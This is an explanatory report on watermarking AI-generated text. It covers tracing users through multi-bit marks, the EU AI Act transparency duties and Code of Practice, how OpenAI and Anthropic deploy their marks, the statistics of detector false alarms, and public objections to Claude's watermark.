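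Unforgeability doesn't prevent someone from reversing a marked text's meaning with one small change. Under the second guarantee, recoverability, a detector that finds a mark also recovers the passage the model originally wrote. If someone has changed "safe" to "unsafe", the checker can see the model's own word. A teacher could also compare a student's essay with the model's version and judge whether the student had used AI in a permitted way. The scheme also guarantees that the model really wrote every recovered passage, so a forger can't make the detector return a false original.

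Lin and colleagues prove that their scheme has these properties, but only when edits replace one symbol with another, and real editing also inserts and deletes words. Unforgeability doesn't stop someone from getting a genuine mark by using the model normally, for example by having Claude translate an article that a person wrote.

### Whether a watermark can identify a user

A zero-bit watermark lets a checker detect only whether the mark is present. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as an account number. Twenty bits are enough to number about a million accounts, and thirty bits about a billion. *ArcMark* (2026) notes that several existing schemes can embed multiple bits without changing the model's average next-token predictions. A distortion-free watermark can therefore identify the user.

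The simplest way to trace a text to a user is to give each user a separate key and test the text against all of them. With a million keys, the provider would have to lower the error rate for each test to 1 in 100 million to keep the overall rate at 1%. If one token in five is an even choice between two words, as in the earlier examples, an average text would need about 3,150 tokens to reach that threshold, compared with 540 for a single key. With a billion keys, it would need about 4,500. Tracing is feasible for a long article but much harder for a short message.

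*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* describes a scheme that can detect a mark in a short passage and trace a longer passage to an individual user, or to a group of users who combined their outputs.

An embedded message can also affect quality. *QuantileMark* (Zhu, Huang and Wan, 2026) explains that when the model has few plausible words, schemes that divide up the vocabulary can assign most of the probability to the words for some messages, while other messages force the program to pick unlikely words. If the message were an account number, some customers would get worse text than others. Zhu and colleagues designed their scheme to avoid this.

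Some of the tools needed for tracing already exist in schemes designed for other purposes. Mistral designed its keyrings to vary the answers to repeated prompts, but a provider could use the same software to sort its customers into 64 groups if it chose the keyring by account.

A provider might want to trace users, for example to find out who used its model for fraud. But the same ability could expose an anonymous critic or a whistleblower. It would also make forgery more dangerous, because a forged mark could incriminate a particular person.

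Anthropic says that nobody could use Claude's watermark or its key to recover information about a user, their organisation or their chats. According to Rijo, OpenAI says its detector doesn't identify the user or reveal prompts or conversations. OpenAI's assurance is narrower because it covers the detector's output, but not necessarily what the watermark contains.

Outsiders could test part of Anthropic's claim without the key. Suppose two accounts send the same 100 prompts, and each prompt leads both accounts to an even choice between the same two words after the same few tokens. If Claude's watermark uses 30 tournament layers and one key, the accounts should agree on at least 89 of the words on average. If each account has its own key, they should agree on about 50. The testers would also need to repeat the prompts within each account, because a provider might change keys at random for every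 request. If answers agreed much more within accounts than between them, the key would appear to depend on the account.

Such a result would be strong evidence against the claim, but finding no difference wouldn't prove the claim true. A provider could put the identifying signal in only a few words, or use a scheme like that of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, whose effects nobody can detect without the key. It could also change the system after the test. An auditor with access to the code and keys could check much more, but only for the version they inspected.

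A text may be traceable to a user even if its watermark contains no information about them. A provider that stores its users' conversations can search them for the text, and a positive watermark test would give it a reason to do so.

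## Applying a watermark under the EU rules

OpenAI had a working text watermark for years before it announced one for its products. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acted when the EU's AI Act required them to.

### Why OpenAI held back

Aaronson recalls that OpenAI's leaders feared losing customers to a competitor whose text was unmarked. In a survey reported by Search Engine Journal, people around the world strongly supported tools for detecting AI text, but almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI added a watermark. People don't always do what they tell a survey, but the only company to mark its text would bear the whole loss of customers, while most of the benefit would go to teachers, editors and other readers.

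OpenAI publicly gave technical and social reasons for not releasing its text detector. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* quotes the company as calling its method highly accurate, even after local changes such as paraphrasing. But people could easily defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. They could also ask the original model to put a special character between every two words, then delete the characters, which changes the context of every word.

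OpenAI also worried that a watermark would affect some groups more than others. Search Engine Journal mentions non-native English speakers, who might face a stigma for using a tool that helps them write.

A legal duty on every provider weakens the commercial objection, because customers who dislike the mark can't avoid it by switching to another provider that obeys the law. Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024 without such a duty, but its example evidently wasn't enough to persuade OpenAI or Anthropic.

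### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat marking and detection as two linked duties, so a provider that marks its text but gives nobody a way to check for the mark doesn't comply.

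The article has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems on the EU market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply. They don't have to mark anything their systems generated before August.

The article itself doesn't mention watermarks. A recital, which is part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives them as one example among several, along with metadata, cryptographic methods, logs and fingerprints. The technique a provider chooses must have four qualities, which the guidelines define roughly as follows:

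- Effective: people can use it to distinguish the system's output from other content.
- Reliable: it identifies unaltered output accurately, across the kinds of content the system produces.
- Robust: it still does so after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- Interoperable: detection works across different providers' systems and marking techniques.

These requirements apply only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. A provider doesn't have to use methods that are still experimental. But feasibility is an objective standard, so a provider can't excuse a poor watermark by citing its own small budget.

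In the guidelines, the Commission also says it wants detection to rely on public standards and, ideally, to run on people's own devices. Today's text watermarks can hardly meet this goal. Detectors that use a secret key would put that key within reach of forgers if they ran on people's devices. The public-key scheme of Fairoze and colleagues avoids this problem but needs thousands of tokens. Until suitable standards exist, providers may use their own detectors.

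Providers outside the EU must comply if they sell their systems there, and in many cases if people in the EU use the output. A business that offers a chatbot under its own name can also count as a provider, even if it builds the chatbot on another company's model. The business may rely on that company's watermark but is still responsible for complying.

The guidelines also address the fear that a watermark could identify its user. Providers shouldn't process information about a text's creator for marking or detection, so a watermark carrying an account number would be hard to defend.

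Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the law and aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

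### Editing, translation and code

The duty doesn't apply when a system only assists with standard editing, or when it doesn't substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. The Commission also excludes some kinds of output that people aren't meant to read as ordinary text. The table lists its main examples for text.

| Output | Mark required? |
|---|---|
| Corrected grammar and spelling, minor polishing | No |
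| Translation | No |
| Transcript of a conversation | No |
| Summary | Yes |
| Rewrite that changes style, structure and meaning | Yes |
| Source code, possibly with its comments | No |
| Single words, image captions, labels | No |
| A model's intermediate reasoning | No |

Internal business documents are also exempt if they are strictly technical, only a fixed group of staff will read them, and the company has safeguards to stop them leaving the organisation.

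These exceptions allow a provider to leave text unmarked but don't require it to. Anthropic goes further than the law requires in at least two cases, by marking translations and, where there is room, code.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press offices could add an AI watermark to releases that people drafted, just by having Claude clean up, translate or format them. The risk is small for cleaning up, since a handful of corrections usually carries too little signal to detect, but it is real for translation. If a company's staff write a press release in German and Claude translates it into English, the English version may well test positive, even though all its content came from the staff and the law did not require a mark.

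Anthropic would find it hard to apply the legal distinction exactly. A user can ask for a translation, a summary and new paragraphs in one request, and the program that samples the tokens has no simple way to detect which of these the model is writing.

A separate rule, Article 50(4), covers visible labels. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI was used, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review leaves the watermark in place, so a newspaper can lawfully print an unlabelled article that tests positive. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg tells companies that the regulatory requirements behind the watermark may matter more to them than the watermark itself.

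### What the Code of Practice adds for text

Article 50(2) sets no minimum length or test procedure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, supplies much of the detail. Six independent experts led the drafting. The Commission says the Code is voluntary and adds no duties beyond those in the Act. According to Anthropic, the Code has around 190 signatories.

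Signing the Code makes it easier to show compliance with the law, but isn't conclusive evidence of it. Regulators will focus on whether signatories do what the Code requires. Providers that don't sign must show compliance another way and can expect more requests for information. News reports sometimes confuse the Code with the law. Information Age, for example, says the law exempts "very short text", a phrase that comes from the Code.

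Signatories must watermark text unless it is very short, and the duty clearly applies to free-form text of more than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The drafters acknowledge that detection may be less reliable at that length than for very long text. Under the Gumbel scheme, for example, if one token in five is a choice between two equally likely words, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would catch only about one in six marked passages of 200 tokens.

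Text in a PDF, a Word document or a web page must carry signed metadata as well as a watermark, because the file can hold both. For plain text, a watermark is enough. Under the Code, a provider's marks are judged together, so one can make up for another's weakness, but plain text has no second mark to make up for a weak watermark.

Under the Code, marks should survive ordinary processing, such as replacing words, inserting and deleting characters, paraphrasing, and translating a text into another language and back. Signatories must also test against people who try to remove or copy the mark. No token-level watermark in use reliably survives paraphrase or translation, so signatories can meet these requirements only because they apply "to the extent technically feasible". The Code sets no minimum detection rate, and signatories test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.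 Two companies whose watermarks differ greatly in strength could therefore both claim to comply.

Signatories must offer a free way to check for their marks, though for plain text they may limit access to verified experts. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. The service must delete submitted text immediately after the test. Users can ask for a signed record of the result, with a timestamp and a hash of the text, which would help in a dispute over what a detector reported. A provider that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still recognises older marked text. If it has changed keys, it will have to keep testing for the old ones, which will increase false positives or reduce sensitivity.

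By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together in some form. They can adopt a standard way to send a query to the right detector, build a shared detector, add a publicly readable "signpost" that identifies which company's detector to use, or propose something comparable.

Signatories to the Code must prohibit customers and others, in their terms of service, from deliberately removing or tampering with metadata. The clause doesn't mention watermarks, so the Code doesn't require providers to forbid users from rewording marked text. A broader ban would be difficult to write because ordinary editing also damages a watermark. Signatories also promise not to offer or advertise tools whose purpose is to get round the marks, but this doesn't bind anyone else.

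### Where each company applies its mark

Google has had the longest experience, and Information Age reports that it now marks most of its AI-generated text.

Anthropic marks text from every supported Claude model worldwide, and users can't opt out. Its help page, the main list of supported models, now includes 19, some from before August 2026. Anthropic applies the mark as the model generates text, so it is present in output from Anthropic's apps, Claude Code, and Claude accessed through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

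Anthropic says it applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a "durable way to scope it by region", and that it will keep looking at other approaches. A freelancer in Canada, for example, may use Claude to write a brochure for a client in Spain, and Anthropic can't tell where the brochure will end up. Marking everything also helps businesses that build on Claude, because the text they receive is already marked. The drawback is that an EU rule now affects people who neither live in the EU nor write for anyone there.

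OpenAI chose a narrower scope. Rijo reports that on 5 October 2026 the company announced it would start watermarking eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, on all plans, over the following weeks. OpenAI didn't explain which text is eligible. API customers anywhere can turn on the watermark for certain models, but it is off by default. OpenAI says that starting regionally gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback".

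OpenAI describes the technology as early and limited, which is a good reason for caution. Leaving the choice to API customers also fits how the law assigns responsibility, because a business that sells its own chatbot often has its own duty to mark the output. That business may already have a better system, or may only produce text that is exempt. But with the watermark off by default, some customers in the EU will fail to mark their text because they don't know they have to, which can't happen with Claude's newer models.

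With the regional approach, the Commission's guidelines also don't settle whether OpenAI must mark an article that ChatGPT writes for a user in New York and that readers in Paris then see. The Commission says that unforeseeable use in the EU shouldn't by itself bring a foreign provider under the rules, but it says this about systems that aren't on the EU market, whereas ChatGPT is on the market there.

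A detector is also less informative when only some of a company's text carries the mark. An essay that tests negative for OpenAI's watermark, for example, may have been written with ChatGPT outside the EU. Anthropic's broader scope removes most of that uncertainty for Claude, although short or edited texts can still test negative.

Information Age lists Meta and Microsoft among the other signatories. Meta and Mistral have published the watermarking methods described earlier, but that does not mean they use them to mark every customer's text.

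California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in the same week as the European duty, requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but it doesn't cover text. Barnes & Thornburg present Claude's watermark as a response to new rules in both places, though only the European rules apply to the text watermark.

### Whether the duty is worth its cost

Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, and the software developer James Padolsey have criticised the law. Between them, they object that it is broader than necessary, burdens honest users most while doing little to stop deceivers, and doesn't address models people run at home.

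The duty to mark text covers a private letter or a bedtime story as well as a fake news report, whether or not anyone would be misled. The visible-label rule is much better targeted, because it applies only to text that someone publishes on a matter of public interest. But the program has to add a watermark while it draws the tokens, before anyone knows whether the text will be published. A narrower rule could exempt whole types of product, such as tools for writing fiction, but it could hardly exempt individual texts based on their later use.

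The objection that detectors mostly catch honest users is stronger. Suppose 1,000 people each have a marked passage of 200 tokens, and 900 leave it alone while 100 change a quarter of the words to hide where it came from. At OpenAI's published detection rates of 80% and 17%, the detector would flag 720 of the first group and 17 of the second. About 98% of the people flagged would not have tried to hide anything. The mark itself does them no harm, but a teacher or employer who treats any use of AI as cheating could. Someone careful about hiding the source can reduce the chance of detection further by having an unmarked model rewrite the whole text.

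People who run a model on their own computers can avoid the watermark even more easily, because they control the software that draws the tokens and can remove the watermarking step or never install it. The Code encourages model developers to build in a watermark, but it doesn't require this of a company that releases only a model and no finished system. Aaronson's worry about unmarked competitors therefore still applies, since a customer who wants unmarked text can get it from a downloaded model.

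Supporters of the mandate reply that a rule can be useful without stopping everyone. Most people do what is easiest, which for many is pasting an answer unchanged. If hiding the source takes another tool and a few more minutes, some won't bother, and others may write the text themselves or admit that they had help. Products that don't watermark their text would also be fewer and harder to find.

This defence is plausible for casual use, but it depends on people expecting somebody to check. As long as only selected organisations can test text, a student or a reviewer has little reason to change their behaviour. Wider access would strengthen the deterrent but also expose more honest users to mistaken accusations.

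The watermarking mandate is a weaker defence against organised deception, which the Commission gives as one reason for the rules. Someone who publishes thousands of fake articles can automate the rewriting as well as the writing, and so does the extra work only once. The mandate could still help platforms find careless operators. The Commission encourages platforms and search engines to preserve providers' marks and make them identifiable, and a site that receives 10,000 unedited articles from one source doesn't need to detect the mark in all of them to notice a pattern.

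## Reading a detector's result

A teacher, editor or employer who tests a text usually wants to know whether somebody broke a rule. A watermark detector measures only how well the words fit one company's key. A fair decision based on that measurement requires some arithmetic and some knowledge of how the writer worked.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of anyone using a text watermark to accuse a writer. Few people could have done so, because Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their detectors. But educational organisations can already apply to Anthropic for access, so such cases may come soon.

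### What a positive result supports

If a detector finds Claude's mark in a text, Claude probably chose many of the words, but the result doesn't show why. Anthropic says the test can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and that a mark isn't evidence of authorship or ownership. OpenAI describes similar limits for textGrain. According to Fan Xiaoli, the company says the mark can't show how much of a text is human work, and the technical report's first author calls it a clue for checking where a text came from.

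A watermark is in the words, so it can be a poor guide to who had the ideas. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, a 2026 article by a philosopher, gives the example of a researcher who isn't a native English speaker and uses Claude to put hard-won findings into fluent English. The paper would carry the same kind of mark as a list of stale productivity tips that Claude wrote from scratch. Earp (2026), in *Watermarks are not the solution*, makes the same point about academic publishing and argues that even perfect detection might reveal little about a person's intellectual contribution.

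A student who takes a whole argument from Claude and then writes it up without looking at Claude's wording will test negative. A teacher who cares about original thinking may therefore miss this student and catch another who did much more of their own thinking.

Checking a text's date can rule out some positive results. Anthropic announced its watermark for Claude in August 2026, so a positive result for that watermark on an essay handed in a year earlier must be a false alarm.

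### How many positive results are false alarms

Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays, and 100 of them carry the watermark the detector looks for. At OpenAI's published rates for short passages, 80% detection with a 1% false positive target, the detector would flag 80 of the watermarked essays and about 9 of the other 900, so about nine in ten flags would be correct. The next table shows how these results change if students edit their essays or if fewer of them used the model.

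| Essays with the mark | Detection rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 17% (a quarter of words changed) | 17 | 9 | 65% |
| 10 | 80% | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| 10 | 17% (a quarter of words changed) | 2 | 10 | 15% |

The false positive rate is 1% in every row, but in the last row about six flags in seven are wrong. So a 1% false positive rate doesn't mean that a flagged essay has a 99% chance of carrying the mark.

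The 17% detection rate is too high for a short passage. Fan Xiaoli reports that OpenAI measured it on 400-token texts, of which the detector caught 92% before any edits and 66% after synonyms replaced a tenth of the words. If editing weakens the signal by the same proportion in a 200-token passage, the detection rate would be about 12%.

The same calculation works for a single essay. A positive result multiplies the odds that the text carries the mark by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. For unedited text, that ratio is 80 by OpenAI's figures. Prior odds of 1 to 9 then become 80 to 9, and prior odds of 1 to 99 become 80 to 99, slightly worse than even.

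The starting odds should be the odds that an essay carries this provider's mark, not the odds that the student used any AI. If 30% of a class used AI but only one in ten of those students used Claude, 3% of the essays could carry Claude's mark. The starting odds also depend on why someone tested the essay. They are higher if a teacher tested one essay because its style changed abruptly halfway through than if the teacher tested the whole year group.

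### What a stricter threshold costs

A university that screens everybody can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before flagging an essay. The next table again has 10 watermarked essays among 1,000. It starts from OpenAI's published rates for psychology passages and uses the bell curve to estimate the rates at stricter thresholds.

| False positive rate | Detected at 200 tokens | Correct flags | False alarms | Detected at 400 tokens |
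|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 8 | 10 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 53% | 5 | 1 | 81% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29% | 3 | 0.1 | 60% |

At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 84% of the flags on 200-token passages would be correct, compared with 45% at 1 in 100, but the detector would miss almost half of the watermarked essays. Doubling the passage length would recover most of the lost detections. Edited text loses a larger share of its detections. If editing has reduced the detection rate to 17% at a false positive rate of 1 in 100, the rate falls to about 4% at 1 in 1,000.

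When the watermark is stronger, a strict detection threshold misses fewer marked texts. Mistral reports that its detector caught 91% to 95% of marked texts of 256 tokens at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, though the company ran these tests itself, on unedited answers.

The rate of false alarms depends on the threshold the operator chooses, and OpenAI's 1% target is not strict. United Nations University argues that false alarms on human writing are less likely than people would intuitively expect, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, predicted in 2026 that the error rate would be "very, very low". They may be right about a detector with a strict threshold.

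A school can also check the false-alarm rate on its own students' work. Essays from before 2022 can't carry any of these marks, so every flag among them is a false alarm. *Watermark in the Classroom* (2025) proposes conformal methods, which compare a new essay's score with scores from earlier work. In the simplest version, if *k* of *n* unmarked essays score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). With 99 old essays the smallest possible p-value is 1%, and with a class of 30 it is about 3%, so one small class can't support a strict threshold. The paper has separate methods for small classes and for small groups of students whose writing differs from the rest. These methods all require a detector that returns a score. OpenAI's gives only a yes-or-no answer, so a school using it could only count the flags.

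### Why a negative result shows little

In the first example, 911 essays would test negative, of which 20 carry the mark. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that an essay carries the mark from 10% to about 2%. If the students have changed a quarter of the words, 974 essays test negative and 83 of them contain marked text, so the chance falls only to 8.5%.

Those figures apply to a single provider. A student may have used another company's model, a model running on a laptop, or ChatGPT in a country where OpenAI doesn't mark its text by default. Claude's text may also test negative if it is short or heavily edited, and Anthropic notes that the same can happen if the text came from a model, platform or feature that didn't support the mark.

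Mowshowitz worries most about people who remove the mark on purpose and then cite the negative result in their defence. A university that had come to trust the test might accept that defence. He expects this to be rare, because few people rework a text until it passes Pangram, a detector anyone can use. He also thinks that deliberate removal would be much stronger evidence of dishonesty than using AI in the first place. That is true if someone can prove the removal, but the negative result is the same whether a student removed the mark or wrote the essay alone.

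Someone accused of using Claude can fairly cite a negative result as one piece of evidence in their defense, especially if the accuser says a long essay came straight from Claude. The result is very weak evidence against a charge that they used another model or reworded the text.

### Proofreading, translation and borrowed sentences

Many texts are written partly by people and partly by machines. The next table estimates how often a test of the whole text would be positive if Claude wrote only part of it. It assumes a text of 1,000 tokens, a false positive rate of 1%, and a test that uses the simple sum of Gumbel scores. It also assumes that each open token is an even choice between two words and that Claude's part is one continuous passage. Anthropic hasn't published its scoring rule, so real rates for Claude will differ.

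| Part that Claude wrote | Positive if 1 token in 5 is open | Positive if half are open |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 80% | over 99% |
| Half | 23% | 95% |
| A fifth | 5% | 23% |
| Three sentences (75 tokens) | 2% | 4% |

A few borrowed sentences raise an essay's chance of a positive result only slightly above the 1% false-alarm rate, so they are a weak explanation for a positive result on the whole essay. Testing those sentences alone detects the watermark more often, about 7% and 44% of the time under the same assumptions, but testing every paragraph this way produces more false alarms.

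Whether proofreading with Claude leaves a detectable watermark depends on how the writer uses it. If Claude lists the mistakes and the writer corrects them, the final text doesn't come from Claude's sampling. If Claude returns a corrected version, the mark is only in the corrections, which are usually too few for a detector to find it. But if asked to "improve" a draft, Claude may rewrite most of the sentences, and the writer may still think of this as proofreading. A positive result is therefore good evidence against a claim that Claude only fixed some commas, but it doesn't count against a claim that Claude polished the whole draft.

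In The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, Todd Carpenter, who runs a standards body for publishing, lists the AI tools he used for his own 2026 article. They include speech recognition, Word's autocorrect, and Claude for fact-checking and criticism. If Claude only commented on the draft, the article contains none of its text for a detector to find. Carpenter fears that a yes-or-no flag will hide such differences in how authors use AI, and that editors will judge authors by the flag.

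Translation is the hardest case to judge fairly, because Claude chooses all the wording of a text whose content came from someone else. A student who wrote an essay in French and had Claude translate it may get as clear a positive result as one who wrote nothing. But the first student can show the French original, and a teacher can compare it with the translation. A school that allows translation software should ask for the original before it tests an essay.

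Quotations can also carry a mark. Mowshowitz expects some signal in his own posts because he quotes Claude and people who have used it, and the detector doesn't separate quoted text from the rest. An editor can delete the quoted passages and test what remains. If the result turns negative, the mark may have come from the quotations, or the remaining text may be too short to test.

### How the evidence compares with a style detector

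Most accusations about AI writing come from style detectors such as Pangram, which look for habits of phrasing and don't need a watermark key. *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners* (Stanciuc, August 2026) reported that a detector had flagged a mathematics professor's opinion piece about falling standards as partly AI-assisted. The professor said she had used AI only for editing. The flag and her account could both be accurate, and a watermark raises the same difficulty.

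Style detectors got a bad reputation for mistaking human writing for AI writing. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, cites a test in which seven detectors together wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. That result comes from older detectors and doesn't fairly describe the best current ones.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that accuracy varied greatly between detectors. The study used 1,992 human passages, including news, blogs, novels and reviews. Pangram made almost no errors, while open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of the human text. The study didn't cover the models of 2026. Its AI passages came from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study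 reveals*.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran a newer test in June 2026 with passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 published writers and predate ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the rest. Each model first imitated a writer whose work it had seen, then wrote a second passage on the same topic from a plain prompt.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed |
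|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 human passages as AI-written. Sixteen of them were fiction, about one in ten of the human fiction passages. Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 that Gemini wrote.

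No errors in 495 passages is a good result, but it is still compatible with a true rate of up to about six false alarms per thousand human essays. The uncertainty is somewhat larger because each writer supplied five passages. The writers were also established authors, so the result is weak evidence about students or people writing in a second language. Pangram reports a far lower rate for its newest version, about 1 false alarm in 24,000 English web documents, as quoted in eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*.

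For unedited text, a good style detector is currently more useful to a teacher than a watermark test. It covers many companies' models, anyone can use it, and in Epoch AI's test it caught almost all the text generated from a plain prompt. OpenAI's watermark detector misses about a fifth of marked 200-token passages, although those are less than a third as long as the passages Epoch AI tested.

With a watermark test, a plain or formal style doesn't make a false alarm more likely, because a false alarm is a coincidence between the text and a secret key. A style detector's mistakes depend on how a person writes, so it may repeatedly flag someone whose prose resembles a model's. Testing a second essay therefore gives an investigator more evidence with a watermark test than with a style detector, though running the same essay through the same detector twice adds none. At a 1% false positive rate,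 two unrelated essays by an honest student would both test positive for a watermark about once in 10,000 times, provided they don't share quotations or stock phrases.

Watermark detectors and style detectors also fail on different texts. Telling Claude to imitate a particular author doesn't remove its watermark, because the program still uses the key to draw each token. Replacing words with synonyms weakens the watermark quickly, but Epoch AI didn't test how this affects style detectors.

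Mowshowitz and another commentator think Pangram is good at not flagging human text that AI has only lightly edited. eesel AI reports that in Pangram's own tests, its newest version labelled 0.01% of AI-polished human texts as fully AI, down from 0.18%. That figure leaves out texts Pangram labelled as partly AI, as it did the Berkeley professor's article.

### Questions to ask before acting

1. **Which test was it?** Only a provider's own detector, or one that has its key, can find its watermark. A website that offers to recognise any AI text is judging style.
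2. **What does the number mean?** A p-value of 1% and a 99% probability that Claude wrote the text are very different claims. The second depends on an assumption about how common marked texts are, and the provider should say what it assumed.
3. **How many texts or passages did someone test?** One positive result among 500 essays, or among 20 paragraphs of one essay, is weak evidence at a 1% false positive rate.
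4. **What was in the passage?** Its length matters, and so do quotations, stock phrases and translated sections. It may be worth removing these and testing again.
5. **What exactly did the rule forbid?** A ban on AI-written essays doesn't clearly cover translation or polishing. If the rule is unclear, a positive result can't settle whether the writer broke it.
6. **What can the writer show?** Drafts, notes, a version history or an original in another language can explain a positive result. Goldbach wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work, and a conversation about the essay tests that directly.
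7. **Can the writer challenge the result?** The law firm alert ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* warns that nobody can confirm a result independently, because only the holder of the key can run the test. An accuser should at least keep the exact text, the date and the detector's full output.
8. **What happens if the result is wrong?** Mowshowitz argues that a university doesn't need the level of proof a criminal court would. A request to see the drafts needs very little evidence. Failing or dismissing someone needs much more, and a watermark result alone isn't enough for it.

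## Judging the public objections

People began arguing over Claude's watermark before anyone outside Anthropic knew how it worked. Anthropic announced on a help page that new Claude models would put an "imperceptible watermark" in their text and that technical details would follow. BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text* dates the announcement to 11 August 2026.

In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’*, published the same day, Gruber guessed that Claude would put invisible characters between the visible ones. He had seen a Reddit thread that correctly described the mark as a pattern in word choice, but he couldn't see how that fit with Anthropic's promise that meaning and quality wouldn't change. The technology writer Siegler, in *You Gotta Fight For Your Write*, recalls making the same guess as Gruber. According to BLOPIG, academics wanted to know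 whether they could remove the mark with a search pattern.

The guess was reasonable. A month earlier, Goedecke had written in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (2026) that Claude Code used look-alike characters to tag suspicious requests from Chinese users, a practice Anthropic later reversed. He had also noticed odd space characters in text copied from ChatGPT, which OpenAI attributed to a quirk of the model.

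On 13 August Michael Lopp, who wrote a well-known book on management, said in *No way to opt out* (Rands in Repose, 2026) that he was furious, was looking for a replacement to use for his writing and was preparing to cancel his subscription. The same day the software vendor NeuBird (2026) called a green list the "leading explanation" for what Claude was doing.

Anthropic's explanation, published on 14 August, made some critics angrier. Gruber's long essay came out the next day. Siegler had made little of the news when he thought the watermark used hidden characters, but now he called the plan "subversion at scale". Lopp added a note to his post but kept his objections. 404 Media attacked the company's idea of writing. Mowshowitz and Aaronson defended the watermark.

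OpenAI's announcement on 5 October seems to have caused much less trouble. Sharma's *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (2026) covered it as ordinary product news. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) had two comments at one count, which is thin evidence but also suggests little objection. Any of several things could explain the calm. OpenAI started only in the EU, left the watermark off by default for API customers and stated the method's limits immediately, and readers had already had two months to get used to the idea.

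### How many people were angry

Nobody appears to have published a representative poll on Claude's watermark. Slashdot quotes Forbes describing "a firestorm on X", and Monash Lens reports that many users cancelled their subscriptions. No public count of cancellations seems to exist, and people who say they will cancel don't always do so.

The comments that journalists and bloggers quote point in both directions. In a CNN article, Kaur, in *What does it mean to put a ‘watermark’ on AI text?*, quotes a Reddit user who feared "a caste of 'dirty' creators". Monash Lens quotes a commenter who thought that only liars would object. Under Lopp's own post, one reader saw no downside to the EU's measure, and another begged him not to use AI for writing at all. (Lopp answered that he only uses it for proofreading.)

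Mowshowitz cites a quick informal survey in which most of the concern came from doubts about the method. The survey can suggest why people worried, but not how many did. One person complained that it had no option for people who thought the watermark was harmless and two years late.

The best available figure comes from OpenAI's earlier survey, in which almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark. But the survey concerned a different product and a step that OpenAI would have taken alone. Users in 2026 have fewer unmarked products to switch to.

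By August 2026, Google had been watermarking Gemini's text for about two years without any comparable protest. Many Gemini users probably never knew about it, though. The lack of protest suggests that people don't notice the watermark while using a chatbot, but it is weak evidence of whether they would accept it if asked.

The protest was loud among professional writers with an audience, but nobody knows how far it extended beyond them, so the objections have to be judged on their merits.

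### Mistakes about the mechanism

The most common mistake was to assume that without a watermark, Claude would always print its one best word. Siegler described the system as switching one possible output for another and compared it to a random synonym generator. A reader of Michael Tsai's *How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content* (2026), a blog post that collected the reactions, suggested asking ChatGPT the same question twice. It gives two different answers, which can't both consist of the best possible words.

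The belief in hidden characters led to other worries. Gruber expected "Hello world" to count as more than eleven characters on sites that limit post length, and he wondered what would happen if someone scanned a printed page instead of copying the text. Claude's watermark adds no characters, so the count doesn't change, and an accurate scan preserves the words, which carry the mark.

A third mistake is the claim that the watermark makes a model favour the same words everywhere. Pangram, which sells a style detector, says that SynthID gives Gemini "a preference for using certain words" and that Google finds the mark by analysing word frequency. That would describe the scheme of Zhao and colleagues, which uses a fixed list of words. In SynthID-Text, the preference for a word changes with the words before it, so counting how often Gemini writes "overcast" would not reveal the watermark. Gruber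 was right about this, though he made other errors.

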